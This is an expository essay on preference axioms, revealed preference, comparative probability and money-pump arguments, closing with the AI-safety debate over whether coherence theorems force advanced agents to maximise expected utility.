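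To see how this produces transitivity, suppose she would take A from {A, B} and B from {B, C}. She must take something from {A, B, C}. If she would take C, the axiom requires her to be willing to take B too, and if she would take B, it requires her to be willing to take A too. So she would take A in any case, and by the axiom she would also take A from {A, C}.

This argument needs a menu of three options. *On the Necessity of Pairs and Triplets* (He, 2012) notes that many well-known results about choice depend on menus of two or three options. An agent who only faces pairs can choose A over B, B over C and C over A without violating the weak axiom, because no two of these menus share two options. Annotators typically supply pairwise comparisons, so ruling out cycles in their choices requires a separate condition.

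Weaker conditions on choice correspond to weaker conditions on preference. Sen's condition *alpha* requires that someone who would take an option from a menu would also take it from any smaller menu that still contains it. His condition *gamma* requires that someone who would take an option from each of two menus would also take it from the two combined. According to *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), choices satisfy both alpha and gamma exactly when they maximise some relation, which need not be transitive. A modest guest who never takes the largest slice of cake violates alpha. She takes the medium slice when there are three, but the small one when the large one is gone. No ranking of the slices by size fits her choices, although one could redescribe her options as "the largest slice left" and "a smaller slice".

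If a theory allows preferential gaps, weak preference can't be defined from strict preference, because an agent who strictly prefers neither of two options may be indifferent or may have a gap. If her preferences are transitive, a small improvement to one option can reveal a gap, but her strict preferences can never show that she is indifferent. This is because, in any transitive preference relation, every tie between different options can be turned into a gap without losing transitivity or changing any strict preference. A theory that allows gaps therefore has to start from weak preference or treat indifference as a second primitive notion.

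Gaps also make "the best option" ambiguous. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) distinguish the *greatest* options on a menu, which are at least as preferred as all the others, from the *maximal* ones, to which the agent strictly prefers nothing. Under completeness, these are the same. If there is a gap between a teaching job and a research job, neither is greatest but both are maximal. Someone willing to take any maximal option would accept either job, just as if she were indifferent. If the teaching job with a raise were added to the menu, she would take that or the research job, but not the original teaching job. This violates the weak axiom, since she was willing to take the original teaching job when the alternative was the research job.

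An observer can detect gaps in a person's preferences only by learning every option she would accept. If the observer sees one pick from each menu, and that pick only has to be maximal, a person who cannot compare any two options could have made any choices. Freer and Martinelli (2021), in *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference*, point out that under this reading of choice, a theory that does not assume completeness has no empirical content. Even a list of several acceptable options needs interpretation. Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, note that it may express indifference or may be an intermediate stage before the final decision.

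### Four preferences that each break one axiom

A von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom does not follow from the other three if some preference relation violates it and satisfies the rest. To check whether we need all four axioms, we can look at four travellers who rank lotteries over Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam.

| Axiom broken | How the traveller ranks lotteries | The violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She scores each city for food and for weather, and prefers a lottery only if its average is higher on both | She does not rank a lottery with better food and worse weather |
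| Transitivity | She prefers L to M if L makes one city likelier and the other two less likely; if any city is equally likely under both, she is indifferent | Her preferences can form a cycle |
| Independence | She prefers whichever lottery has the likelier most likely city, because she wants to know where she is going | She is indifferent between Cardiff and Bangkok for certain, but after mixing each half and half with Cardiff, she prefers Cardiff for certain to the coin toss |
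| Continuity | She prefers the lower chance of Amsterdam, and considers the chance of Cardiff only to break ties | She prefers Bangkok to Cardiff with even the smallest risk of Amsterdam |

The second traveller's case is the least obvious. Suppose she compares three lotteries, with the chances of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam in that order: A = (50%, 30%, 20%), B = (20%, 50%, 30%) and C = (30%, 20%, 50%). Subtracting B from A gives (+30, −20, −10), so only Cardiff is likelier under A, and she prefers A to B. She likewise prefers B to C, since only Bangkok is likelier under B, and C to A, since only Amsterdam is likelier under C.

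She nevertheless satisfies independence. Mixing two lotteries with a third shrinks the difference between them but does not change its direction:

$$[\,pL + (1-p)N\,] - [\,pM + (1-p)N\,] = p\,(L - M)$$

Her rule depends only on whether each of the three differences is positive, negative or zero, and multiplying them by a positive p does not change their signs. Her preferences are complete, because the rule gives a result for every pair. They are also continuous, because if none of the three differences is zero, a small enough change in the probabilities does not change any of their signs.

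Conversely, independence implies that preferences depend only on the direction of the difference between two lotteries. Suppose L − M equals L′ − M′. Then mixing L half and half with M′ produces the same lottery as mixing M half and half with L′. By independence, the preference between L and M is the same as the preference between their mixtures with M′, and the preference between L′ and M′ is the same as the preference between their mixtures with M. These are the same two mixtures, so L ⪰ M exactly when L′ ⪰ M′. Given independence, transitivity is then equivalent to requiring that two favourable changes in succession make a favourable change. The second traveller breaks this rule, since she finds the changes from C to B and from B to A favourable but likes A less than C.

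### How continuity can imply completeness

These examples depend on the exact wording of the axioms. Under the continuity axiom in the four-axiom list, often called *Archimedean*, strict preferences hold under small changes. The mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor instead used an axiom about limits. If a sequence of mixtures of two lotteries approaches a limit, and each mixture is at least as preferred as M, then the limit must be too. Given completeness and independence, the two axioms are equivalent, so the choice between them seems to be a matter of taste.

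Without completeness, the choice of continuity axiom matters a great deal. In *Continuity and completeness under risk*, Dubra (2011) proved that if a transitive preference relation satisfies independence and contains at least one strict preference, then any two of the Archimedean axiom, the Herstein-Milnor axiom and completeness imply the third. Assuming both continuity axioms, Archimedean and Herstein-Milnor, therefore implies completeness for these relations.

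The traveller who scores food and weather illustrates why. Suppose lottery M averages 5 for both, L averages 8 for both, and N averages 2 for food and 8 for weather. A mixture with weight λ on L and 1 − λ on N averages 2 + 6λ for food and 8 for weather. She prefers it to M whenever λ is above one half. At exactly one half, it ties with M on food and is better on weather. Her rule leaves a gap there, although she prefers every mixture just above one half, so she violates the Herstein-Milnor axiom. She could relax her rule and prefer a lottery that is at least as good on both scores and better on one. She would then prefer the mixture at one half, but the slightest further chance of N would bring back the gap, which violates the Archimedean axiom. Wherever a region of ranked options borders a region of gaps, one of the two axioms has to fail.

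Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, had found the general version, which needs neither lotteries nor independence. It applies to any *connected* set of options, meaning one that is not split into separate pieces. All amounts of money between zero and a hundred euros form such a set. If preferences over a connected set are transitive, include at least one strict preference and are continuous in both ways, they are complete. Giarlotta and Watson (2020) restated the theorem so that the preferences determine which options count as close together. Connectedness is then partly an assumption about the preferences.

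*Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık, 2018) went further for lotteries. It dropped independence and weakened transitivity, requiring only that indifference is transitive and that swapping an option for an equally preferred one preserves any strict preference. The two continuity axioms then imply both completeness and full transitivity. The traveller with the cycle satisfies both continuity axioms, so by this result her indifference cannot be transitive. She is indifferent between (60%, 20%, 20%) and (50%, 30%, 20%), and between the second lottery and (40%, 30%, 30%), but she prefers the first to the third.

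Theories of incomplete preferences have to give up one of two kinds of continuity. Robert Aumann, who pioneered such theories in 1962, found the two equally plausible. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, call an assumption *hidden* when the theorem's other assumptions already imply it. Removing a hidden assumption shows which of the remaining axioms a critic of completeness has to reject, although it does not make the theorem more general.

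### What finite data can refute

Two theories may disagree yet fit exactly the same observations. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010) made this idea precise in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*. A data set is a finite record of observations that may leave many pairs of options uncompared. It refutes a theory if no preferences fit both the theory and the data. The *empirical content* of a theory is the weakest theory that the same data sets would refute.

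Their main theorem identifies the kind of axiom that captures empirical content. Every claim of a theory is refutable if and only if the theory has a list of axioms of the form "for all options, not (this observation and that observation and ...)". Transitivity fits this form:

$$\text{for all } x, y, z: \ \text{not } (x \succeq y \ \text{ and } \ y \succeq z \ \text{ and } \ x \not\succeq z)$$

provided an observer can record that x is *not* at least as preferred as z.

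Whether completeness has this form depends on the same proviso. If the record only contains entries such as "A is at least as preferred as B", a missing entry may just mean that nobody asked. If it can also contain "A is not at least as preferred as B", completeness becomes the refutable claim that no pair has such an entry in both directions. An annotation interface with a "cannot compare" button could supply these entries, but one that only lets annotators pick a winner cannot, however many annotators use it. An observer who cannot record the absence of a ranking could never refute "all pairs are ranked", even though it is a theory about all cases, and Karl Popper held that such theories are refutable, as "all swans are white" is.

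The existence of a utility function has no empirical content beyond completeness and transitivity. The standard example is an agent who ranks pairs of numbers by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no assignment of real numbers to all the pairs represents them. Even so, a utility function can fit any finite data set she produces. To guarantee a utility function, theorists add a *separability* axiom, which requires a countable set of options with at least one member at or between any two strictly ranked options. Dale (2022) proved in *The Model Theory of Falsification* that this axiom adds nothing refutable to any theory of preference stated in first-order logic, which can generalise over options but not over sets of options. If finite data fit such a theory, they also fit a version of it with only countably many options,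 where separability holds automatically. Dale's theorem supports Itzhak Gilboa's view that the axiom is a drawback we accept to get a convenient mathematical model.

Finite data also cannot refute the von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity axiom if the other three axioms hold. For example, the traveller who will not accept any added risk of Amsterdam violates continuity, but any finite set of offers has a smallest non-zero difference in the risk of Amsterdam between two lotteries. If that difference is one in a million, an expected utility maximiser with utilities of 1 for Cardiff, 0 for Bangkok and −10 million for Amsterdam would make all the same choices as the traveller.

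An axiom with no empirical content of its own can gain some when combined with others. Chambers and colleagues give an abstract example, which we can make concrete with mushrooms. Suppose a test can detect a certain toxin but can never establish its absence. The claim that every mushroom in a wood contains the toxin is irrefutable. The claim that slugs never eat mushrooms containing the toxin can be refuted, but only by a mushroom that tests positive and has been eaten by a slug. Together, the two claims imply that slugs eat no mushrooms in the wood, so a single slug-eaten mushroom there refutes the pair without any test.

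Khan and Uyanık found the same effect with continuity. No finite set of choices can refute continuity alone. But if a person choosing between amounts on a number line is never indifferent between different amounts, continuity makes her preferences transitive. Suppose she picks 1 from {0, 1}, 2 from {1, 2} and 0 from {2, 0}. These choices form a cycle, so if we keep the assumption that she is never indifferent, her preferences cannot be continuous. Whether continuity is a mere technicality therefore depends on what else the theory assumes.

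### From hidden preferences to observed choices

The theory of preference maximisation is about a ranking that nobody observes directly. In *General revealed preference theory*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017) write it as five axioms: the ranking is complete, it is transitive, its strict part is defined in the usual way, it agrees with every observed weak preference, and it agrees with every observed strict preference. These are equivalent to the *strong axiom of revealed preference*, which mentions only observations and forbids any cycle of observed preferences in which at least one is strict. Although it is called an axiom, it is an infinite list of them, with separate axioms for cycles of two options, three options and so on.

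No finite part of this list is enough. A finite list of such axioms exists only if there is a limit on how much data it takes to show a violation, and a cycle can have any length. Suppose annotators have compared a thousand responses in a ring, with each one beating the next and the last beating the first. If any one comparison is removed, a ranking fits the remaining data perfectly. If the annotators had compared every pair and never declared a tie, checking every group of three would be enough, because the responses in any longer cycle would include three that form a cycle. When most pairs are missing, the check has to cover long cycles too.

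The general theorem of the 2017 paper is that this kind of translation works whenever all the axioms about the hidden ranking are statements about all cases. Such a theory has an equivalent list of axioms that are only about observations, and if a computer can enumerate the original axioms, it can enumerate the new ones. Without this restriction, the translation can fail. Suppose that, in some theory, every man can be paired with exactly one woman, and the pairing is unobservable. An infinite population may have too few women even though both groups are infinite, and no axiom about who is a man and who is a woman can express the difference between this case and one with enough women.

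### Axioms of invariance

*Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2024) classes independence as an *invariance axiom*. Such axioms require that two options keep their ranking when both change in the same way. Independence applies this to mixing both options with a third lottery, *stationarity* to postponing two rewards by the same time, and *homotheticity* to multiplying two bundles of goods by the same factor.

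Such axioms let us infer a lot from a few observations. Suppose someone prefers an apple tomorrow to a banana in two days, and an apple in two days to a banana tomorrow. She has never compared an apple today with a banana today. If her preferences are stationary, she must prefer the apple. Otherwise she would like a banana at least as much as an apple on every day, and her preferences would form a cycle. She would prefer an apple tomorrow to a banana in two days, like that banana at least as much as an apple in two days, prefer that apple to a banana tomorrow, and like that banana at least as much as an apple tomorrow.

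This suggests a general test. We add to the observed comparisons every copy that results from changing both options in the same way, then look for a cycle with at least one strict preference. Caradonna and Chambers prove that if the order of the changes never matters, as with delays, any data without such a cycle fit some complete and transitive preferences that satisfy the axiom.

If the order does matter, the test can miss a contradiction. Suppose someone chooses between plans for which fruit to eat each day, and x and y are two such plans. She prefers an apple followed by x to a banana followed by y, and a banana followed by x to an apple followed by y. Stationarity here means that adding the same fruit to the start of two plans does not change how she ranks them, so these choices require her to prefer x to y. She also prefers cherries followed by y to dragonfruit followed by x, and dragonfruit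 followed by y to cherries followed by x, which requires her to prefer y to x. No stationary preferences fit all four choices. Yet the observed comparisons and their copies contain no cycle, because an apple followed by a banana is a different plan from a banana followed by an apple. Caradonna and Chambers devised a more complicated test for these cases, based on a technique for automated theorem proving.

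They also prove that transitive preferences with gaps that satisfy independence, at least for mixing proportions that are fractions, can always be extended to complete preferences that satisfy it too. The extension keeps every existing strict preference. Adding independence therefore does not help to detect gaps from data that record only what people preferred.

### Comparisons of likelihood

Bruno de Finetti hoped that a short list of simple axioms would also be enough for comparisons of probability. His axioms require a person's ranking of events by likelihood to be complete and transitive. No event may rank below an impossible one, and a certain event must rank above an impossible one. If an event excludes two others, adding it to both must leave their ranking unchanged. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) explains that every ranking that comes from probabilities satisfies these axioms,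 but that some rankings that satisfy them do not come from probabilities. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed this in 1959 with a counterexample that has five states.

Here it is as a race with five runners, using the four comparisons as Caradonna and Chambers give them. Someone thinks that:

- a win for 2 is likelier than a win for 3 or 5;
- a win for 1 or 5 is likelier than a win for 2 or 3;
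- a win for 3 or 4 is likelier than a win for 2 or 5;
- a win for 2, 3 or 5 is likelier than a win for 1 or 4.

No probabilities fit all four comparisons. Across the four "likelier" sides, runners 1 and 4 each appear once, and runners 2, 3 and 5 each appear twice. The same counts hold for the other sides, so the probabilities on each side add up to the same total. But each comparison requires the "likelier" side to have the larger probability, so its total would have to be larger.

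A person can nevertheless hold these opinions and satisfy all of de Finetti's axioms. If the runners have weights of 6, 8, 3, 10 and 5, all four comparisons are ties: 8 against 3 + 5, 6 + 5 against 8 + 3, 3 + 10 against 8 + 5, and 8 + 3 + 5 against 6 + 10. She can rank events by total weight and break these ties as in the list, keeping the same direction when both sides gain the same extra runners. There are no other ties, so her ranking is complete, transitive and unaffected by adding the same runners to both sides.

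In 1964, Dana Scott restated the missing conditions in terms of linear algebra. They apply to two lists of events of the same length where, in every state, the same number of events on each list occur. If each event on the first list except the last is at least as likely as its counterpart on the second, then the last event on the first list must not be likelier than its counterpart. This gives de Finetti's rule about common additions for lists of two and transitivity for lists of three. The race violates the condition for lists of four. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) presents these conditions as an infinite set of *finite cancellation* axioms. No fixed length of event list is enough for every number of states.

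*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) notes that Scott's proof relies on a theorem about separating sets with a plane. The proof represents each comparison as an arrow. Either some assignment of probabilities agrees with all the arrows, or the arrows, some of them perhaps repeated, add up to zero. The same geometry applies to lotteries. A finite set of strict preferences between lotteries fits expected utility unless the differences between preferred and rejected lotteries, with suitable positive weights, add up to zero. The traveller's cyclic preferences don't fit expected utility because their differences, (+30, −20, −10), (−10, +30, −20) and (−20, −10, +30), add up to zero.

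Caradonna and Chambers replace the infinite list with a single search for cycles. Suppose each ticket pays one euro if a given runner wins, and the person with the opinions above holds tickets on 1, 2 and 4. She would swap 1 and 4 for 2, 3 and 5, which leaves her with 2, 2, 3 and 5. She would then swap 2 and 3 for 1 and 5, then 2 and 5 for 3 and 4, and finally 3 and 5 for 2. Each swap looks like an improvement to her, but she ends up with tickets on 1, 2 and 4 again.

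Savage avoided the infinite list by assuming that the states can be divided ever more finely. De Finetti's simple axioms are sufficient when there are enough coin tosses available for comparison. So a theorist can use either a short list that includes an assumption like Savage's, or an infinite list of conditions that apply to five runners without adding coin tosses.

### Is any list canonical?

Expected utility over lotteries has many minimal lists of axioms, which can start from weak preference, strict preference or choice. The sure-thing principle can replace independence, although Fishburn and Wakker warn that the equivalence is less elementary than some people had thought. With Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom, independence is needed only for indifferent lotteries. If the second continuity axiom replaces completeness, the theory loses only the agent who is indifferent between everything.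 Because an axiom in one list may be derived from other axioms in another, calling it "the" foundation of the theory is not very informative.

Any two lists of axioms with the same empirical content forbid the same finite patterns of observations, so the set of all forbidden patterns is a canonical description of what the theory implies for data. This set is usually infinite and redundant, because every pattern that contains a forbidden one is also forbidden. It also depends on what an observer can record. For example, adding a "cannot compare" button to an interface changes the empirical content of completeness without changing anyone's preferences.

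This description leaves out too much when axioms serve as norms. Chambers and colleagues themselves stress that an irrefutable normative theory can be worth having, and cite a theory of fairness on which everyone should be indifferent between their own share and some common reference bundle. Irrefutable axioms can also affect choices that nobody has offered yet. Finite data could not distinguish the traveller who refuses every added risk of Amsterdam from the one who gives it a utility of −10 million. But if both were offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and Cardiff with a one-in-a-billion risk of Amsterdam, the first would refuse the gamble and the second would take it. A preference model fitted to their earlier choices would have to predict one or the other, and the model's form, not the data, would determine which.

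## Does violating the axioms make an agent exploitable?

The best-known argument for satisfying the axioms is the money pump. According to this argument, something must be wrong with a person's preferences if they lead her to pay for what she could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to make this case for all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. He thinks it succeeds for completeness, transitivity and independence, and almost succeeds for continuity.

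### The standard pump

A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and she holds a ticket to Cardiff. A dealer offers to swap it for a ticket to Amsterdam, and then to swap that for a ticket to Bangkok. She accepts both offers. Then he offers to return the Cardiff ticket in exchange for the Bangkok ticket and ten euros. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok by enough to outweigh ten euros, she accepts that too. She now has her original ticket and ten euros less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

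This works only on someone who considers each offer without thinking about later ones. If the traveller knows about all three in advance, she can reason backwards from the last one, a method called backward induction. At the last offer, she would pay to swap Bangkok for Cardiff. Accepting Bangkok would therefore leave her with Cardiff minus ten euros, while declining it would leave her with Amsterdam. She prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff even without the fee, so she would decline. The first offer is therefore a choice between Amsterdam and Cardiff. She takes Amsterdam, which she prefers to her original ticket, and pays nothing. A dealer who succeeds only by hiding the later offers shows little about her preferences, because anyone can lose money to someone who knows more.

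### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson's version catches travellers with foresight as well. The dealer announces up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series. The traveller can first pay ten euros to keep Cardiff and send him away. If she declines, he offers her Bangkok for Cardiff, and if she declines that too, he offers her Amsterdam for Cardiff. She reasons backwards, starting with the last offer:

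| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last: Amsterdam for Cardiff | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Accept |
| Second: Bangkok for Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam, since she would accept the last offer | Accept |
| First: pay €10 to keep Cardiff | Cardiff minus €10 | Bangkok, since she would accept the second offer | Accept |

She pays ten euros for a ticket she could have kept for free by saying no three times. If small changes in price do not affect her preferences, the dealer can add earlier rounds to the series, each with a larger fee than the one after it, until she pays him over a million euros at the start.

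Backward induction often relies on predictions about what someone would do after an irrational choice, when she has little reason to trust her own rationality. Gustafsson's series avoids this because the choice that backward induction leads to ends the series at once. The argument only needs to assume that the traveller is rational, and expects to remain so, as long as she has made no mistake. Suppose she could decline the first two offers without making a mistake. She would still be rational at the last offer and would take Amsterdam. But she could have foreseen this, and she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, so declining Bangkok was a mistake. Now suppose she could decline to pay without making a mistake. She would then accept Bangkok, but she prefers Cardiff minus ten euros to Bangkok, so declining to pay was also a mistake.

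She might instead adopt a rule against any step that can lead to an outcome she would never pick from the full menu. Cardiff minus ten euros is such an outcome, because plain Cardiff is also on the menu. Gustafsson replies that the argument above still counts her refusal as a mistake, and he describes a pump that this rule cannot block. Suppose she holds a raffle ticket with equal chances of the three holidays. After the draw, the dealer will offer to swap her prize for the holiday she prefers to it, for twenty euros, and she will accept. Each prize would be swapped for a different holiday, so her chances of each stay equal, but she will be twenty euros poorer whichever she wins. Before the draw, the dealer offers to leave her alone for ten euros. She pays, although she could have kept the ticket for free. The rule does not help, because she foresees losing either ten euros or twenty, and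 she would never pick either result from the full menu.

### What the argument assumes

Besides the cyclic preferences, the argument needs these premises:

- *Unexploitability*: it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. This is what makes the traveller's payment a sign of irrationality and not just bad luck.
- *Separability*: at each choice, only the options that remain matter. This is why she takes Amsterdam at the last offer, whatever she declined before, and all the backward reasoning starts from there.
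- *No rational luck*: if a set of preferences would force someone into irrationality in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. This turns a contrived story about a dealer into a verdict on people who will never meet him.
- *Margins*: anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least some tiny amount to get it. This guarantees that there is a fee she will pay.
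- *Possibility*: the series of offers could actually occur.

The premise about possibility can fail if preferences depend on the alternatives. Someone may prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing to go mountaineering would make him a coward. These preferences are not cyclic if "staying at home as a coward" and "staying at home" are different outcomes. But if any difference were enough to make two outcomes distinct, nobody would violate an axiom. Gustafsson therefore treats outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, so his argument depends partly on a view about what people may reasonably want.

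Critics also object that money-pump arguments would condemn faultless preferences. Suppose someone prefers more money to less, and an exploiter offers her one euro after another without end. She can stop at any point and keep her winnings. Each offer looks worth accepting, but if she accepts them all, she must return everything and pay a fee. Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require her to accept every offer, because she would foresee the result and decline at the start. He grants that she cannot avoid missing a sure gain, since wherever she stops, she could have had a euro more. A money-pump argument must therefore treat only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, not every failure to do as well as one could.

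### From cycles to transitivity

An agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell three from one and prefers three. She cares only about taste, so she is indifferent between the amounts she cannot tell apart. The Upfront Money Pump does not work on her, because she has only one strict preference.

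One way to exploit her is to use tiny fees to turn her preferences into a cycle. If every cent matters to her, a fee should break a tie. She would then prefer one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, and two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents. But she would also prefer three lumps for two cents to one lump for free. However, the premise that a fee breaks ties is itself a special case of transitivity. Someone who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston may still be indifferent if Boston costs a dollar.

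Gustafsson's other construction avoids that premise. The coffee drinker compares three tickets, each of which gives her a number of lumps that depends on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn:

| Ticket | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Ticket X is better than ticket Y if the ball is red, and otherwise she is indifferent between them. In the same way, Y is better than Z if the ball is blue, and Z is better than X if it is green. If she prefers a ticket that is never worse than another and sometimes better, she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so the Upfront Money Pump works on her again.

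Neither construction works against someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. These preferences also violate transitivity, so the argument for the full axiom has to assume completeness. Gustafsson defends completeness with a separate money pump, but an agent with preferential gaps can avoid it by following a simple policy. Without completeness, his arguments still rule out any loop of weak preferences that contains a strict one. The strong axiom of revealed preference forbids the same loops in observed choices.

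### Can the traveller stick to a plan?

The traveller could decide in advance to decline all three offers and then do so, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. This would defeat the Upfront Money Pump, so Gustafsson examines what sticking to the plan would involve when the dealer finally offers her Amsterdam, which she prefers to Cardiff.

If her preferences are unchanged, sticking to the plan means choosing the holiday she likes less. The plan made sense when she adopted it because it promised her Cardiff without a fee. By the last offer, however, her only alternative to Cardiff is Amsterdam, and declining Amsterdam gains her nothing she wants. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she now likes Cardiff best, she has escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, which seems to confirm that something was wrong with them. If the plan makes her unable to accept Amsterdam,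 she had a way of binding herself at the start that was not part of the original problem. The dealer could also present her with a version in which binding herself costs more than ten euros.

She might also care about keeping to plans, or about not being exploited. In that case, the last offer is a choice between "Cardiff, as planned" and "Amsterdam, after breaking my plan", and her preferences over these options need not form a cycle. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because once the reasons for a plan have lapsed, having made it is like a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality, which restricts only the structure of preferences, not their content.

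Gustafsson's case is strongest when the traveller makes each choice afresh, and weaker against someone who denies separability and thinks that rationality applies to whole plans. By that standard, declining all three offers is a good plan, since it leaves her better off than paying. Gustafsson replies that every choice is made at a particular time, and when the last offer comes, she must still do something she would rather not do.

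### Do theorems force advanced agents to maximise expected utility?

Writers on AI safety have often made a stronger claim. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an online reference entry, starts with Steve Omohundro's example of someone who wastes money on taxi rides because their preferences between San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland are cyclic. It then describes theorems as showing that an agent without coherent preferences must be following a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Advanced AI systems would presumably avoid such strategies, so it seems to follow that they will maximise expected utility.

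Thornley and Hendrycks (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the results that people cite for this claim and found that none of them proves it:

| Result | What it proves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be represented by probabilities and utilities | Dominated strategies |
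| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Dominated strategies and preferences |
| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the laws of probability make a guaranteed loss possible | Conditions on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximise expected utility for some probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences |

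They add that a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which seems to be where the claim originated, overlooks completeness. Gustafsson's book does connect the axioms to exploitation, but its arguments depend on disputable premises about rationality and are not a theorem. In the endless series of euros, every strategy is dominated by another, so even an expected utility maximiser cannot always avoid dominated strategies.

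To illustrate the Dutch book theorem with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suppose the man is 51% confident that his egg is good and also 51% confident that it is rotten. He will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the egg is good, and 51 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is rotten. Together the bets cost him $1.02 and return exactly $1, so he loses two cents either way. Conversely, Lehman and Kemeny proved in 1955 that if the prices of bets obey the probability axioms, no finite set of those bets can guarantee a loss.

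Even so, the man won't necessarily lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that he can refuse to bet, and that a generous bookmaker could instead buy the two bets from him and guarantee him a profit of two cents. Being open to a Dutch book can also be reasonable. Someone who is unsure whether a complicated statement is a logical truth is vulnerable in this way, but may have good reasons for doubt. Most importantly for the AI argument, the theorem assumes that the agent wants money and constrains only its beliefs. The traveller could have flawless probabilities and still prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff, Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam.

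The complete class theorem comes closer. In the omelette example, using the saucer has a utility of 9 if the egg is good and 6 if it is rotten, and throwing the egg away has utilities of 6 and 7. If we add an act with utilities of 7 and 6.2, neither of these two acts beats it in both states, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, averaging 7.5 and 6.5. The new act is therefore dominated, and no probability of a good egg would make it the best choice. The saucer is undominated, and it is the best choice for any probability between 1/4 and 6/7.

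Abraham Wald and David Blackwell proved the general result. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, explain it geometrically. Each act is a point on a graph with one axis for each state, and the acts and all their random mixtures together form a shape. The undominated acts lie on its outer edge. At each of them, a straight line (or a plane, when there are more than two states) touches the shape, and its slope gives probabilities for which that act is best. In general, the theorem also needs technical conditions and allows for acts that are only limits of such best choices. Conversely, an act that is best for some probabilities is undominated if every state has a positive probability. Without that condition, someone who is certain that the egg is good might not mind choosing an act that is needlessly bad if the egg is rotten.

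The theorem starts from a number for each act in each state and averages those numbers over coin tosses. It therefore derives the agent's probabilities but assumes its utilities, and an agent with preferential gaps has no single table of utilities. Which acts are dominated also depends on the chosen numbers. Polson and Zantedeschi describe a forecaster who predicts each coin toss from the frequency of heads so far, so after three tails she considers heads impossible. If the penalty for ruling out something that then happens is infinite, a more cautious forecaster who gives heads a 12.5% chance does better for any coin that can land either way. This argument against her fails if the penalty has a limit.

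### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Thornley and Hendrycks's post that every theorem has assumptions, and he offered a small theorem of his own. It concerns an agent that has a price for switching between any two possible worlds and never loses money overall on a round trip. If the agent would pay five euros to go from world 1 to world 2, and three euros to go from world 2 to world 3, it must demand at least eight euros to return to world 1. Shah noted that his theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. Thornley replied that the theorem rules out cycles but does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. The two agreed on what the complete class theorem implies for agents with complete and transitive preferences. Shah thought it was normal to leave such assumptions out of an informal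 summary, but Thornley thought this hid what the argument was supposed to prove.

Another commenter said that *There are no coherence theorems* was like denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because you reject the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. The comparison is unfair to the post, because Arrow's theorem does prove what people cite it for once they state its assumptions. The same commenter posed a more serious challenge by asking for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences.

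Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, responded with a theorem that involves no trades or exploiters. An agent moves between states without any uncertainty, and only the state at the final time T has value. The value of being in state s at an earlier time t is the value of the best state the agent can go to next:

$$V(s,t) = \max_{s' \text{ reachable from } s} V(s', t+1)$$

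Suppose a traveller can fly to any of our three cities every day for a week, and only her final location matters. Her policy is to stay wherever she is. If this policy is optimal, Cardiff must be at least as valuable as Bangkok, because she stays in Cardiff when she could fly to Bangkok. She also stays in Bangkok when she could fly to Cardiff, so the two must be equally valuable. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so her policy is optimal only if all three cities have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the policies that are optimal only when all final states are equally valuable are exactly those whose inconsistent choices link all the final states in this way.

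Their theorem answers the common objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The objection holds if every step can have its own reward, but not if only the final state counts. As they acknowledge, the theorem leaves out uncertainty. It also does not answer Thornley and Hendrycks, because it assumes that each final state has a numerical value. A traveller with preferential gaps between all three cities could stay put without losing anything by her own standards, because she prefers neither of the other cities to the one she is in. Wentworth and Lorell say that coherence is about the preferences that choices reveal, but her choices do not reveal whether she is indifferent between the cities or has preferential gaps.

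### From possible cases to real agents

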